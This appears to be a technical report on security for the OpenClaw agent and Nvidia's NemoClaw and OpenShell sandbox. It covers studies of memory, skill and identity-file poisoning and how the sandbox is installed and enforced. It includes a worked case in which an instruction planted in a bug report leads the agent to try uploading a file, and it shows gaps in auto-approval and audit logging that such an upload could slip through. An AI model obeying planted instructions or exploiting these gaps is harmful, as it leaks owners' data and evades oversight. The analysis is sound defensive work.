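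Attacks succeeded 24.6% of the time on average when the agent's stored files were clean. The average rose to 64.3% after researchers tampered with the files that describe the agent's identity and rules, 68.3% after they added malicious skills, and 74.4% after they altered the agent's memory. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model, but attacks on it succeeded between 33.1% and 55.4% of the time after tampering, up from 10.0%. The researchers delivered their prompts through Telegram and installed the skills themselves, so the figures don't measure how likely an attacker is to get a prompt or a skill to the agent.

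Telling the agent not to change its memory or identity files without the owner's approval cut successful tampering from 87.0% to 5.0%, but it also blocked most of the legitimate updates the agent needs in order to learn. The share of legitimate changes it accepted fell from 100% to at most 13.2% with every model.

A newer version of OpenClaw had a similar problem. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines planted rules that survive after their source has gone. In its example, the agent prepares an ordinary expense summary in a later conversation but names the attacker's choice of company as the recipient of the money. When OpenClaw 2026.7.1 had stored such a rule, the rule changed its later decision in about 75% of cases. Across the study's four combinations of agent and model, an average of 56% of cases ended with the attacker's choice in finished work that showed no sign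 of anything unusual, so an owner checking whether the job was done would probably miss the attack. However, the records were invented, and the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working rule, which made storage more likely.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included NemoClaw in a similar test, which used 330 automatically generated cases and seven harnesses. Two members of the team list Nvidia as an affiliation. Attempts to plant harmful material in OpenClaw's persistent files succeeded 65.7% of the time, averaged over four models. That rate probably overestimates the success of attacks in general, because the team kept only cases that had already worked on OpenClaw in a trial run.

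NemoClaw has no results for Gemini, so a fair comparison has to be made separately for each model. With GPT-5.4, NemoClaw cut the attack success rate from 64.7% to 37.3%, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks. The rate fell from 81.3% to 71.3% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 62.0% to 60.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A sandbox can limit what an agent can access, but an agent that learns must still be able to write to its own memory.

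### OpenClaw's own repairs

OpenClaw has changed since most of these tests. The security company Trail of Bits audited it under an OpenAI program and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 contain fixes for every flaw the developers could act on. Some flaws involved permissions that didn't carry over properly between steps of a task, or that stayed in force during a long task after the owner withdrew them.

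These repairs should make OpenClaw's own permission checks more reliable, but they don't stop a model from following a planted instruction when the agent already has permission to carry it out. OpenClaw 2.0 also added a sandbox for untrusted code and a local store for passwords and keys. The sandbox is off by default and the store doesn't encrypt its contents, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register.

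## What the NemoClaw command installs

NemoClaw builds a sandbox around OpenClaw during installation, so the user doesn't have to turn one on. The user types one command and answers some questions, and the command installs a set of connected programs. OpenClaw runs in a container, and the software that supervises it runs outside.

### Before the command

Nvidia's *Prerequisites* page recommends 16 GB of memory and 40 GB of free disk space, twice the minimum. The machine also needs Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, and container software. A container is a group of processes with its own view of files and the network. On Linux, it shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system.

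Docker is the default container software. In May, users had to install it themselves, but the installer can now do this on Linux. Mac users must first start Docker Desktop or an alternative, Colima, and Windows users need WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. Some Linux and WSL2 users can instead choose Podman, which runs containers without administrator rights.

When the installer sets up Docker automatically, it can add the user's account to a group that controls Docker. Nvidia warns that members of this group can affect the machine as if they were its administrator. Any program the user runs outside a sandbox then gains the same power. This could include an older copy of OpenClaw, because NemoClaw creates a new copy and does not restrict one that is already running.

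### The installation in order

The command downloads a script that prompts the user to accept a notice about third-party software. The script then installs Node.js (if necessary), OpenShell, and NemoClaw's command-line tool. By default, it uses the release that Nvidia maintains as "last-known-good", which may not be the newest. Since version 0.0.136, the installer has also tried to send Nvidia anonymous reports of completed operations, unless the user sets a variable to disable them.

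A setup wizard then starts. Nvidia's *NemoClaw Quickstart with OpenClaw* gives this order:

1. The user picks an agent: OpenClaw, Hermes or Deep Agents.
2. The user picks a model provider, meaning the service or local program that runs the model. The menu has up to nine entries, including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Ollama, a program for running models at home.
3. The user picks a model, enters an access key if the provider requires one, and names the sandbox. The suggested name is "my-assistant".
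4. A review screen shows these choices. The user can change them, quit or continue.
5. NemoClaw registers the provider with OpenShell and offers web search through Brave or Tavily. It also offers seven messaging services, of which WeChat, WhatsApp, Microsoft Teams and Google Chat are experimental.
6. NemoClaw starts the sandbox and sets up OpenClaw.
7. The user picks a level of network access. "Balanced" is the default, and the others are "Restricted" and "Open".

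On a DGX Spark, some DGX Stations and Windows machines, the installer may offer to skip most of these questions. This express option selects a local model and the Balanced policy, so a user who presses Enter accepts a set of network rules without reviewing them.

NemoClaw downloads an image for the sandbox, about 2.4 GB compressed, which contains the packaged files from which Docker starts a container. It identifies the image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, and stops if it can't find the exact image for that release, so a standard installation can't silently substitute a different one.

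Nvidia also provides a long prompt for people who want a coding agent to do the installation. It tells the agent to ask one question at a time, get permission before changing the system, and never ask for passwords or keys in the chat. The user instead types keys into a local form, after the agent has checked the form's files against published digests. These rules are sensible, but they are instructions to a model, and Nvidia itself justifies OpenShell by arguing that instructions alone can't reliably restrain an agent.

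### Reaching the agent

When setup finishes, NemoClaw prints a summary with the address of a dashboard, normally port 18789 on the user's machine. The user can chat with the agent in the dashboard through a browser, or run `nemoclaw launch my-assistant` to chat in a terminal. Users who set up Telegram can also message the agent from a phone.

The full dashboard address contains a token that logs the browser in, so Nvidia advises treating it as a password. Outside WSL, the dashboard accepts connections only from the same machine, which avoids the exposed control panels that many early OpenClaw owners created. Under WSL, it listens on every network interface so Windows can reach it, which makes the token more important.

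Changing the web search or messaging choices usually requires rebuilding the sandbox. NemoClaw first copies the agent's entire home folder, including its memory and any files it has made. If NemoClaw finds credentials in the folder, or content it can't inspect, it stops before replacing the old sandbox.

### The parts and their connections

Nvidia's *Architecture Details* describes most of the parts below. The supervisor belongs to OpenShell, and Nvidia describes it in that project's documentation.

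| Part | Location | Job |
|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw command-line tool | Host machine | Runs the wizard and later handles status checks, backups and upgrades |
| Blueprint files | Host machine | Specify the sandbox image, default policies and model connection |
| OpenShell gateway | Host machine, as a background process | Stores credentials, manages sandboxes and forwards some model requests |
| Supervisor | Inside the sandbox in older designs, separate in newer ones | Checks outgoing connections and supplies credentials |
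| Sandbox | Docker container | Holds the agent and limits its access |
| OpenClaw with a NemoClaw plugin | Inside the sandbox | Runs the agent's working loop and tools |
| Model provider | Outside the sandbox, locally or in the cloud | Runs the model |

The blueprint in this table is a versioned package of settings, narrower than the ready-made configurations on Nvidia's product page. NemoClaw checks that the package is compatible with the installed OpenShell and agent, and that its digest matches the expected value. It then works out which OpenShell resources to create or update, and creates them by running OpenShell's own commands.

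### From a Kubernetes cluster to one container

At launch, OpenShell ran a small Kubernetes cluster inside a Docker container, according to an early version of Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works*. The cluster used K3s, a lightweight version of Kubernetes, and each sandbox was a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. This was a complex setup for one assistant on a laptop, although it resembled how companies run software on shared servers.

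Standard installations no longer use that design. In *NemoClaw v0.0.39 release*, ericksoa announced that new Linux installations would use a gateway that controls Docker directly. The same release moved Macs with Apple chips to a virtual machine, but they now use Docker too. The gateway normally runs as an ordinary process on the host, and the sandbox is a single Docker container. Older installations still use K3s.

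Nvidia's *Prerequisites* page still warns that K3s uses memory during setup, in almost the same words as the repository did in May. The warning is probably outdated, because the architecture page states that the default setup does not use K3s. OpenShell can still run on a full Kubernetes cluster, which suits a team sharing servers.

The supervisor has also moved. Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which it ran inside every sandbox and started the agent as a restricted process. By October, Nvidia (2026) was describing a supervisor that runs "completely separate to the sandbox". Both designs use out-of-process enforcement, which means applying the rules from a program separate from the agent, but an agent that escaped its restrictions would be much closer to the supervisor if they shared a container.

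NemoClaw's managed installations require exactly version 0.0.116 of OpenShell, so their users can't upgrade OpenShell until Nvidia changes that requirement.

### One request through the system

Suppose the owner asks through Telegram for a to-do list based on the day's messages, having chosen one of Nvidia's hosted models during setup. The request passes through the system as follows:

1. OpenClaw collects the owner's message from Telegram's servers. It has only a placeholder for the Telegram access token, and OpenShell substitutes the real token as the connection leaves the sandbox.
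2. The NemoClaw plugin adds a short summary of the sandbox's network and file rules to the text for the model. The owner doesn't see this summary in the chat.
3. OpenClaw adds the conversation and the list of tools, then tries to send everything to Nvidia's model server.
4. The supervisor checks the destination, the type of request and the program making it. If the policy allows the connection, the supervisor replaces the placeholder for the model key and sends the request on.
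5. The model provider runs the model, which asks for a tool that fetches the messages.
6. OpenClaw runs the tool inside the sandbox. If the tool opens a file, the kernel applies the sandbox's file limits. If it contacts a server, the supervisor checks that connection too.
7. OpenClaw returns the result to the model. Once the model has written the list, OpenClaw sends it to Telegram through another checked connection.

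Here the gateway mainly supplies the supervisor with rules and credentials. It does more for custom or local providers that use a shared route. For these, OpenClaw sends its request to `inference.local`, an address that works only inside the sandbox. Nvidia's *Inference Routing* explains that OpenShell's privacy router removes any credentials the sandbox supplied, adds the real ones and forwards the request to the model configured for that gateway.

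The plugin is the only part of NemoClaw's own code that runs in these steps. Its summary also includes instructions for the agent to try permitted actions before reporting that they are impossible, and to distinguish a policy refusal from a network fault. These instructions should make the agent less confusing to use, but the policy rules apply whether or not the model reads the summary.

### Running an agent directly in OpenShell

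In its launch post for OpenShell, Nvidia promised that Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, could run "unmodified" inside it. On PyPI, a public software library, Nvidia also describes both as working "out of the box", along with OpenCode and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. The developer supplies the same kind of key the agent would use elsewhere.

Nvidia's *Installation* page gives a single command that sets up OpenShell's command-line tool, a local gateway and a policy prover, which checks proposed rule changes for risky new access. The developer then creates a sandbox containing the chosen agent. With Claude Code, the supervisor would check the agent's connections much as it does for OpenClaw in the Telegram example, but no NemoClaw plugin would describe the rules to the model.

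The agent's code is unmodified, but the developer has to do work that NemoClaw would otherwise handle, such as choosing suitable rules, connecting chat services, and backing up the agent's files before a rebuild. Someone who wants an assistant to answer Telegram messages for months will probably miss this help, though a programmer using Claude Code for an afternoon may not.

OpenShell on its own can also run an agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, while NemoClaw's standard installation uses a container.

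OpenShell is increasingly a separate product. On 10 November, Barkley (2026) announced in *NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* that Nvidia was contributing it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the non-profit that also hosts Kubernetes. The organizations that build OpenShell into their products will govern it there. On 1 December, Delgado (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access* that OpenShell was also coming to Perplexity's Portable Computer and ServiceNow's Arc desktop agent.

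### Hermes, Deep Agents and NeMo Relay

Nvidia originally defined NemoClaw as "the OpenClaw plugin for NVIDIA OpenShell". It consisted mainly of an OpenClaw plugin and a Python blueprint that set up the sandbox. This tied the package closely to one harness, although OpenShell wasn't limited to running a particular program.

Nvidia has since written a separate integration for each harness, because they have different plugin systems, settings files and ways of storing data. Version 0.0.39 extended support for Hermes, which saves successful ways of working as skills. Users could now connect Hermes to its own model provider during setup and later change models without rebuilding the sandbox. LangChain unveiled its blueprint for Deep Agents on 8 July, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's NemoClaw Blueprints Support Three AI Agent Harnesses* (2026). NemoClaw installs Deep Agents Code, a version for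 programming that LangChain has tuned for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models.

Each NemoClaw release has its own three sandbox images, one per harness. The installer checks that all three belong to the same release before using any of them. In July, Nvidia also made NemoClaw reject outdated Deep Agents base images, which could otherwise have ended up in a new sandbox unnoticed.

The three harnesses don't have identical features. Nvidia's installation prompt has the coding agent skip messaging for Deep Agents, for instance, so the Telegram example wouldn't work there without further effort. The release notes also mention a fourth harness, Pi, but it isn't yet an option in the prompt.

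Developers can also use these blueprints with NeMo Relay, another Nvidia component, which EconoTimes reports lets them monitor an agent's activity. OpenShell controls what the agent can access, so it would allow every connection in the Telegram example even if the agent wasted an hour fetching the same messages. Monitoring could reveal that problem, but it can't stop the agent on its own.

### Release status

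By late October NemoClaw had reached version 0.0.140, and Nvidia still called it an early preview. Its behavior may change without notice, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's promise on the product page to move teams "from prototype to governed deployment".

According to the release notes, version 0.0.140 includes fixes for backups, failed installations and sandbox recovery, but an upgrade can still delete the existing command-line tool's source files and then fail to find the new release. The user then has to fix the lookup problem and rerun the installer to restore the command.

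## Limits on files, processes and network access

OpenShell restricts an agent by limiting its surroundings instead of adding to its instructions. An owner could write "never send files to unknown websites" in the text that OpenClaw gives the model. The model would usually comply, but a prompt injection could override the instruction, or the instruction could drop out of a long conversation, as Summer Yue's probably did. A limit on the sandbox doesn't depend on the model's memory or judgment, because the agent can't send the file unless a rule permits the connection.

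### Enforcement outside the agent

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor have their own guardrails. In its launch post for OpenShell, Nvidia calls these valuable but says they run inside the program they guard, so an attacker who takes over the agent may take over its guardrails too. OpenShell runs the whole agent, including its guardrails, within limits that a separate program enforces. Nvidia claims that "the agent cannot override them, even if compromised".

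*OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, an article by the analyst firm Futurum, calls out-of-process enforcement the standard companies should demand from every system for running agents. That seems right for rules OpenShell can check from outside the agent, such as "no connections to this server". Such enforcement helps much less with "ask me before deleting anything important", because a request to delete a precious email looks the same from outside as a request to delete junk. For rules like that, the owner still depends on the agent's instructions. Nvidia's "cannot" also assumes that OpenShell and the Linux kernel have no exploitable flaws.

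### Safety, capability and autonomy

In the same post, Nvidia argues that a long-running agent needs safety, capability and autonomy at once, and that existing approaches reliably provide only two:

- An agent that is safe and works alone, but lacks the tools and data it needs, can't finish the job.
- An agent that is safe and capable, but needs constant approval, turns its owner into a babysitter.
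- An agent that is capable and works alone, with full access, has nobody but itself to enforce its rules.

Nvidia considers the last combination the critical failure. OpenClaw running directly on a laptop with the owner's permissions and no sandbox is a fair example.

All three cases are real, but safety, capability and autonomy come in degrees, so an owner doesn't have to choose two and give up the third entirely. For example, an owner might let an agent sort messages alone but still want to approve every payment. OpenShell involves the same trade-off, because its default of refusing unlisted connections reduces capability, each approval reduces autonomy, and each new permission reduces safety.

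OpenShell enforces limits from outside the agent, so an owner who wants safety can set them once instead of watching the agent's steps. This works best for a job that needs few permissions, all known in advance, such as reading one code repository and running its tests. It works less well for a personal assistant that gets a new kind of request every day, because nobody can list all the permissions it will need beforehand.

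The launch post exaggerates when it claims that the infrastructure for running such agents more safely "didn't exist, until now". Open Source For You points out that OpenShell builds on security mechanisms that Linux already had, and OpenClaw had an optional sandbox. Nvidia combined these mechanisms, gave them one policy file, and added network rules suited to agents.

### The comparison with browser tabs

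In what Nvidia calls the "browser tab" model, the runtime isolates each session and checks permissions before any action. The comparison is accurate about who grants permission. When a web page tries to use the camera, the browser, which the page doesn't control, prompts the user to allow or deny access.

But a web page starts with almost no access to the computer and seldom needs more, whereas people install an agent so that it can use their files and accounts. Browsers also keep websites apart, so one site can't read a bank statement open in another tab. OpenShell separates sandboxes from one another and from the host, but within a sandbox the agent's email, downloads and memory are all together, and an instruction planted in one message can affect what the agent does with the rest. An owner could get closer to the browser's separation by running several agents, each with its own sandbox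 and a narrow job, but then no single assistant would have access to everything.

OpenShell checks connections, file access and certain requests to the kernel, but not every step the agent takes, so "before any action" is also too broad. Nvidia's post also says that an agent "cannot execute an unreviewed binary", meaning a program that nobody has vetted. Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference*, which lists the fields of a policy file, has no field for this. A policy can name the programs that may use a given network connection, but not the programs that may run. An agent can apparently write a script in its working folder and run it there. The actual protection comes from the limits on the agent, which also apply to the script.

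### Files

Landlock is a feature of the Linux kernel that lets a process give up access to files. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page, each rule pairs an object, such as a folder and everything in it, with the actions a process may take on it. When a process applies a set of rules to itself, the rules also bind any processes it starts later. This matters because agents do much of their work by starting other programs.

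An OpenShell policy lists the folders the agent can only read and those it can also write to. Everything else is inaccessible. In a typical setup, system folders such as `/usr` and `/etc` are read-only, while the working folder and `/tmp` are writable. The agent can look up a setting in `/etc`, but Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, blocks any attempt to change it. Since the agent is already in a container, Landlock is a second barrier. It mostly protects the programs and settings inside the sandbox, along with anything the owner has shared from the host.

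According to Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices* guide, Landlock's default setting, `best_effort`, lets OpenShell start the sandbox without any Landlock restrictions if the kernel is older than version 5.13 or none of the listed folders will open. OpenShell logs a high-severity warning, and the agent can then use any file that its user account can. If only some of the folders won't open, OpenShell skips them, and the agent has less access than the owner intended.

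The stricter setting, `hard_requirement`, stops the sandbox from starting in either case. Nvidia recommends it wherever a gap would be unacceptable and suggests `best_effort` for development. An assistant that holds someone's correspondence for months seems to need the stricter setting, although its owner may not know the setting exists.

### Processes

OpenShell runs the agent under a Linux user account without administrator (root) rights and rejects any policy that would run it as root. An attacker who broke out of the container would therefore start with few privileges on the host.

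OpenShell also uses seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, for instance to open a file or start another process. Ordinary programs need many of these calls, so the filter blocks only a selected group, which the owner can't edit. The blocked calls include `ptrace`, which lets one process inspect and control another, `mount`, which attaches new file systems, and `bpf`, which loads small programs into the kernel. Attackers use calls like these to escape from containers or spy on other processes.

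In the design that Nvidia documented in May 2026, the supervisor applied the restrictions in a fixed order when it started an agent:

1. It set up the network and blocked the most dangerous system calls for itself.
2. The agent's new process entered its isolated network.
3. The process switched to the unprivileged account.
4. It disabled core dumps, which are copies of a crashed program's memory and may contain secrets.
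5. It applied the Landlock rules.
6. It applied the full seccomp filter.

The order matters because some steps would prevent others. The full filter blocks the system call that the process uses to enter its network, so the filter has to come last. The process also needs to read account information in `/etc` before Landlock restricts it.

None of these controls depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. Deleting a file uses an ordinary system call, and an agent with write access to the working folder can delete everything in it.

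### Outbound connections

A network namespace is a separate set of network connections that the kernel gives to a group of processes. In the May design, the sandbox's namespace had one link, which led to a proxy, a program that makes connections for other programs. Many programs use a proxy only if they are configured to. Inside OpenShell, a program that ignored its proxy settings still had no other route to the internet.

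Nvidia's newer design keeps the sandbox cut off from the network and also uses seccomp to hold network operations until a supervisor outside the sandbox decides on them. A component inside the sandbox identifies the program and reports what the program is trying to do. This component makes no policy decisions because it shares the sandbox with an untrusted agent.

Most internet traffic is encrypted, so a proxy can normally read a connection's destination but not its contents. OpenShell creates a certificate for each sandbox and makes the programs inside trust it, so the proxy can decrypt a request, check it, and encrypt it again for the real server. Some programs can't work this way, and the owner can turn decryption off for their destinations, but OpenShell then can't apply any rule there that depends on the contents.

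OpenShell applies extra checks to internal addresses. It always refuses connections to addresses such as 169.254.169.254, where cloud companies give temporary login details to the machines they rent out. In May, it also refused connections to all private addresses, such as those of an office database, unless the policy listed them by number. By June, according to Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, an exact hostname in the policy was enough. This is easier, but the owner now has to know which hostnames lead to internal machines.

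### Rules that can change while the agent runs

OpenShell fixes the rules for files and processes when it creates the sandbox. The owner can change the others at any time.

| Layer | Mechanism | Can the owner change it in a running sandbox? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Landlock | No, the owner must create a new sandbox |
| Processes | Unprivileged account and seccomp | No, the owner must create a new sandbox |
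| Network | Isolated network, proxy and policy rules | Yes |
| Models | Separate route for model requests | Yes |

The fixed rules are inconvenient for someone who forgot to include a folder, but a hasty approval can't weaken them.

Changes to the network policy take effect without a restart. According to Nvidia's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the supervisor closes connections that it opened under the old policy, and programs have to reconnect under the new one. An owner who withdraws a permission mid-task therefore cuts off traffic already in progress, which OpenClaw's own permission checks had sometimes failed to do. If the supervisor receives a faulty policy, it refuses all new outbound connections by default until it receives a valid one.

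The one exception is direct connections, which OpenShell can allow so that programs such as database clients don't have to use web requests. At startup, OpenShell installs what these connections need, so a sandbox created without any can't add one later.

A company can also set a global policy, which replaces the policies of all its sandboxes and blocks changes to individual ones.

### Matching a network rule

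Each block of network rules contains a list of destinations and a list of programs. OpenShell checks a request in this order:

1. **Destination.** The host and port must appear in the block, for example `api.github.com` on port 443.
2. **Program.** The program making the connection must appear in the same block. OpenShell gets its location from the kernel, and it also looks at the programs that started it. It takes a digest of each program on first use and refuses the connection if the file changes afterwards.
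3. **Method.** For web traffic that OpenShell inspects, the method must match. `GET` fetches data, `POST` and `PUT` send it, and `DELETE` removes something.
4. **Path.** The part of the address after the hostname must match too, for example `/repos/acme/website`.

The owner can use a preset instead of writing out methods and paths. `read-only` allows `GET` and two other methods that don't normally change anything. `read-write` adds `POST`, `PUT` and `PATCH`, but not `DELETE`, and `full` allows everything. The owner can also add rules that forbid particular requests and override the permissions.

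This is more precise than a list of approved websites, because a policy can let an agent read a project's bug reports without letting it file one. But three details make a policy weaker than it looks.

OpenShell checks methods and paths only if the block specifies a protocol, such as `rest` for ordinary web services. Otherwise, it checks only the destination and program, then passes along anything they exchange.

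Even when a policy specifies a protocol, OpenShell defaults to `audit`, according to the May and June guides. In this mode, it logs a request that uses a forbidden method or path but lets it through. To block the request, the owner has to write `enforcement: enforce`. Nvidia's sample policy in the May edition of the *Policy Schema Reference* omits this line for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Under the documented default, OpenShell would log an attempt to publish a package there but still forward it, although the sample describes the access as read-only.

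Nvidia recommends starting in audit mode to learn what the agent needs, then enforcing the rules later. This avoids broken tasks but leaves the method and path rules unenforced while the owner knows the agent least. Unlisted destinations stay blocked in both modes.

The program check blocks programs that aren't on its list, such as one the agent has just downloaded. But if the list includes `curl`, a common tool for transferring data, the agent can run it. The check narrows the routes out of the sandbox, but it can't identify who or what prompted a transfer.

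OpenShell can also inspect traffic that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A rule can allow a tool called `submit_report` and forbid one called `delete_resource`. Rules can't yet restrict what the agent passes to a tool, so an agent allowed to use `submit_report` can submit any report.

### A blocked upload from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks an agent to summarize the open bug reports in a GitHub repository. The developer writes this policy, adapted from Nvidia's examples:

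```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  include_workdir: true
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc]
  read_write: [/tmp]
landlock:
  compatibility: hard_requirement
network_policies:
  github_read:
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
        access: read-only
        enforcement: enforce
        protocol: rest
        port: 443
```

The agent can write to its working folder and `/tmp`, and it can use `curl` to read from GitHub. Requests to the model use a separate route and need no entry here.

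The agent fetches the bug reports. The program, host, port and method all match `github_read`, so OpenShell allows the request. One report contains a planted instruction to upload `notes.txt`, a file in the working folder, to `files.example.net`. The agent follows the instruction and runs `curl` again.

Landlock lets `curl` read the file because `curl` has access to the working folder. The supervisor then looks for a block that contains both `curl` and `files.example.net` on port 443. There isn't one, so it refuses the connection before any of the file is sent. Through the standard proxy, `curl` receives an error with the code `policy_denied` and a short explanation, which the agent can read.

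**The log entry.** In the format that Nvidia's *Sandbox Logging* page describes, the entry would look like this, after the time:

```
OCSF NET:OPEN [MED] DENIED /usr/bin/curl(64) -> files.example.net:443 [policy:- engine:opa] [reason:no matching policy]
```

OCSF is an open standard for security records. `NET:OPEN` marks an attempt to open a connection, `MED` is the severity, and 64 is the process number. The dash means no policy matched. The entry doesn't include the file's name or show that this was an upload, because OpenShell refused the connection before `curl` could send its request.

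**The proposed change.** OpenShell can draft a rule itself from the denials it has seen. Here it knows only the program, host and port, so its draft would probably let `curl` exchange anything with `files.example.net`. A feature called Policy Advisor, which is off by default, lets the agent propose a rule too. Nvidia's *Use Policy Advisor* recommends asking for one method and the smallest safe path. The developer might then see this summary:

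```
Endpoints: files.example.net:443 [L7 rest, allow PUT /inbox/notes.txt]
```

The proposal waits outside the sandbox, where the agent can't approve it. The developer lists pending proposals with `openshell rule get`, then approves or rejects this one. OpenShell passes the reason for a rejection to the agent, which may revise its request or give up. After an approval, OpenShell loads the new rule and the agent can try again.

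The developer should reject this proposal because nobody asked for the upload. The rule is as narrow as Nvidia recommends and nothing in it reveals the problem, so only someone who remembers the original task will notice. The agent also sends a rationale, but the model that wrote it has read the planted text and may repeat the attacker's excuse. Nvidia sensibly tells reviewers that they are approving the rule and that the rationale is supporting context.

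If the agent had tried to post the file as a new bug report on GitHub, the destination and program would have matched, but OpenShell would have refused the request at the method check. The log would have shown the `POST` and its full path, giving the developer more information to judge by.

NemoClaw users can handle blocked requests in OpenShell's terminal dashboard, which shows each request's host, port and program, plus its method and path if available. Nvidia's documentation is inconsistent about how long an approval lasts. NemoClaw's instructions say it lasts until the sandbox stops, but Nvidia's *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent* (2026) and the OpenShell guides say that approvals survive a restart and end only when the owner recreates the sandbox. It is safer to assume that an approval survives a restart and remove the rule by hand after the task.

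### The cost of approvals

Every refusal causes a delay. *feat(policy): add agentic approval loop* (zredlined, 2026), a proposed change to OpenShell, describes a test run in May in which a Codex agent was refused when it tried to write a file to GitHub. The agent proposed a new rule about four seconds after the refusal, and the new policy was active six seconds later. The write succeeded about 14 seconds after the first attempt. However, a script approved the rule. An agent that needs a person's approval might wait longer, for example if that person is asleep, though the design avoids using model tokens during the wait.

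Frequent requests also make people careless. Someone who has approved 30 harmless connections before lunch will probably approve the next one without reading it, and an attacker needs only one. The obvious way to reduce the interruptions is to approve something broader, but each broad rule gives up some of the protection:

- A rule without a protocol allows any method, path or content.
- A rule for every program, written `/**`, removes the program check.
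- A `*` in a path can match several folders at once, so `/repos/*/issues` covers more addresses than it seems to.
- A rule that lists two programs and two destinations permits all four combinations, even if the owner had only two in mind.

OpenShell catches some cases of the last mistake. If an update would permit a combination that the owner didn't ask for, OpenShell rejects the whole update or keeps the new permission in a separate rule.

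There appear to be no public figures on how often OpenShell users receive requests or how many they approve. The nearest data are for another product, OpenAI's Codex. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an automatic reviewer cut interruptions about 200-fold and caught 96.1% of malicious behavior. That reduction would take an owner from 40 requests a day to one every five days. However, about one in 26 malicious actions would still get through, and the figures don't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

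The change that zredlined proposed would bring automatic approval to OpenShell without using a language model as the judge. OpenShell's policy prover would compare the policy before and after each proposed rule and answer four questions:

1. Does the rule open the special addresses where cloud machines obtain login details?
2. Does it let a program whose traffic OpenShell can't inspect reach a service for which the sandbox has credentials?
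3. Does it let a program use credentials with a destination it couldn't reach before?
4. Does it allow a new method at a destination where the program already uses credentials?

If the answer to all four questions was no, OpenShell would approve the rule in about a second. Otherwise, it would send the rule to a person. Automatic approval would be off unless the owner turned it on.

These questions protect accounts well, but they wouldn't stop the upload in the example above. The sandbox has no credentials for `files.example.net`, and `curl` makes ordinary web requests, so all four answers would be no. OpenShell would approve the attacker's rule, and `notes.txt` would be uploaded before the developer saw anything. The test run included this kind of approval for a harmless download from an address for which the sandbox had no credentials. The prover can't distinguish a useful download from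 a leak because it examines only the rule, not the task.

The proposal was still a draft at the end of May, and it left review of context by a language model for later. OpenShell 0.1.0 followed on 28 September, with a walkthrough called *Add Runtime Controls to AI Agents with NVIDIA OpenShell*. *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA* (Blanco, 2026) lists the sandbox, access controls and formal verification of policies among that version's features. Before turning on automatic approval in any version, owners should check whether it covers destinations without credentials.

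### What the audit log records

At launch, Nvidia promised "a full audit trail of every allow and deny decision". Its April documentation went further, claiming that OpenShell recorded every network connection, process event, file policy decision and configuration change. But *OCSF JSON Export*, in the November documentation, describes record collection as "best-effort, not a guarantee of complete audit history".

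| Event | What OpenShell records |
|---|---|
| Outbound connection | Program, host, port, decision and usually the matching rule |
| Inspected web request | Method, address and decision |
| Policy change | Who made it, which resources it affected and whether it succeeded |
| Program start | Program name and process number, in the sandbox container's own log |
| File rules | The rules at startup and any folder it skipped, in the container's own log |
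| Individual file reads, writes and refusals | Nothing |
| Contents of requests and replies | Nothing |

The missing file records are the biggest gap for an investigator. If an agent tried to open a forbidden folder 50 times, Landlock would block it every time, but the log would record none of the attempts. After a leak through a permitted connection, the log could show that `curl` contacted a server at 14:05, but not which file it sent. Leaving out the contents does keep the log from becoming a second copy of the owner's private messages.

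The log also doesn't record why the agent acted. According to Nvidia's *Observability Overview*, OpenShell can forward an agent's own record of its model calls and tool use to another system, but forwarding is off by default and works only if the agent produces such a record.

OpenShell doesn't keep a complete history by default. It always writes the short log entries, but the owner must enable the full records. To keep logging from delaying enforcement, it drops new lines from its console output if 1,024 are already waiting. It keeps three daily files in each format. With Docker, these files are in temporary storage, so a company that needs them later must copy them elsewhere before the container is removed. The company must also collect the sandbox container's log separately, because program starts and file rules don't appear in the main log stream, according to Nvidia's *Accessing Logs*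 page.

Rule names in the log can also be misleading. In the May test run, the log listed the successful write to GitHub under a rule named `github_api_readonly`, a name that remained in the log even though the approval had added write permission.

Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell* reports that OpenShell 0.1.7, released on 3 November, produces log records only in the newest OCSF version, which breaks tools that expect an older one. NemoClaw's October releases required OpenShell 0.0.116, so their logs and controls may differ from those in the November documentation.

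Docker's *Audit logging* page describes a comparable log for Docker's own AI sandboxes. The log records every policy decision, including who triggered it and which rule matched, but customers need a separate paid subscription and a central company policy to get it. OpenShell's log is free and available to a single user with a laptop.

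## Model routing and protection of credentials

An agent's requests to a model carry more private material than most of its other traffic. To summarize a letter, for example, OpenClaw sends the model the letter, the conversation so far and some background files. Network rules can limit which servers receive this material. At launch, Nvidia also promised a privacy router that "keeps sensitive context on-device" and uses cloud models such as Claude and GPT "only when policy allows".

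As documented, OpenShell sends every request to the provider the owner has chosen, whatever the request contains. It protects the owner's access keys fairly well, but the privacy of the owner's documents depends mostly on the provider.

### The path of a model request

In NemoClaw's original design, which some installations still use, OpenClaw sends its model requests to `inference.local`, the address that works only inside the sandbox. In its OpenShell documentation, Nvidia describes what happens to a request:

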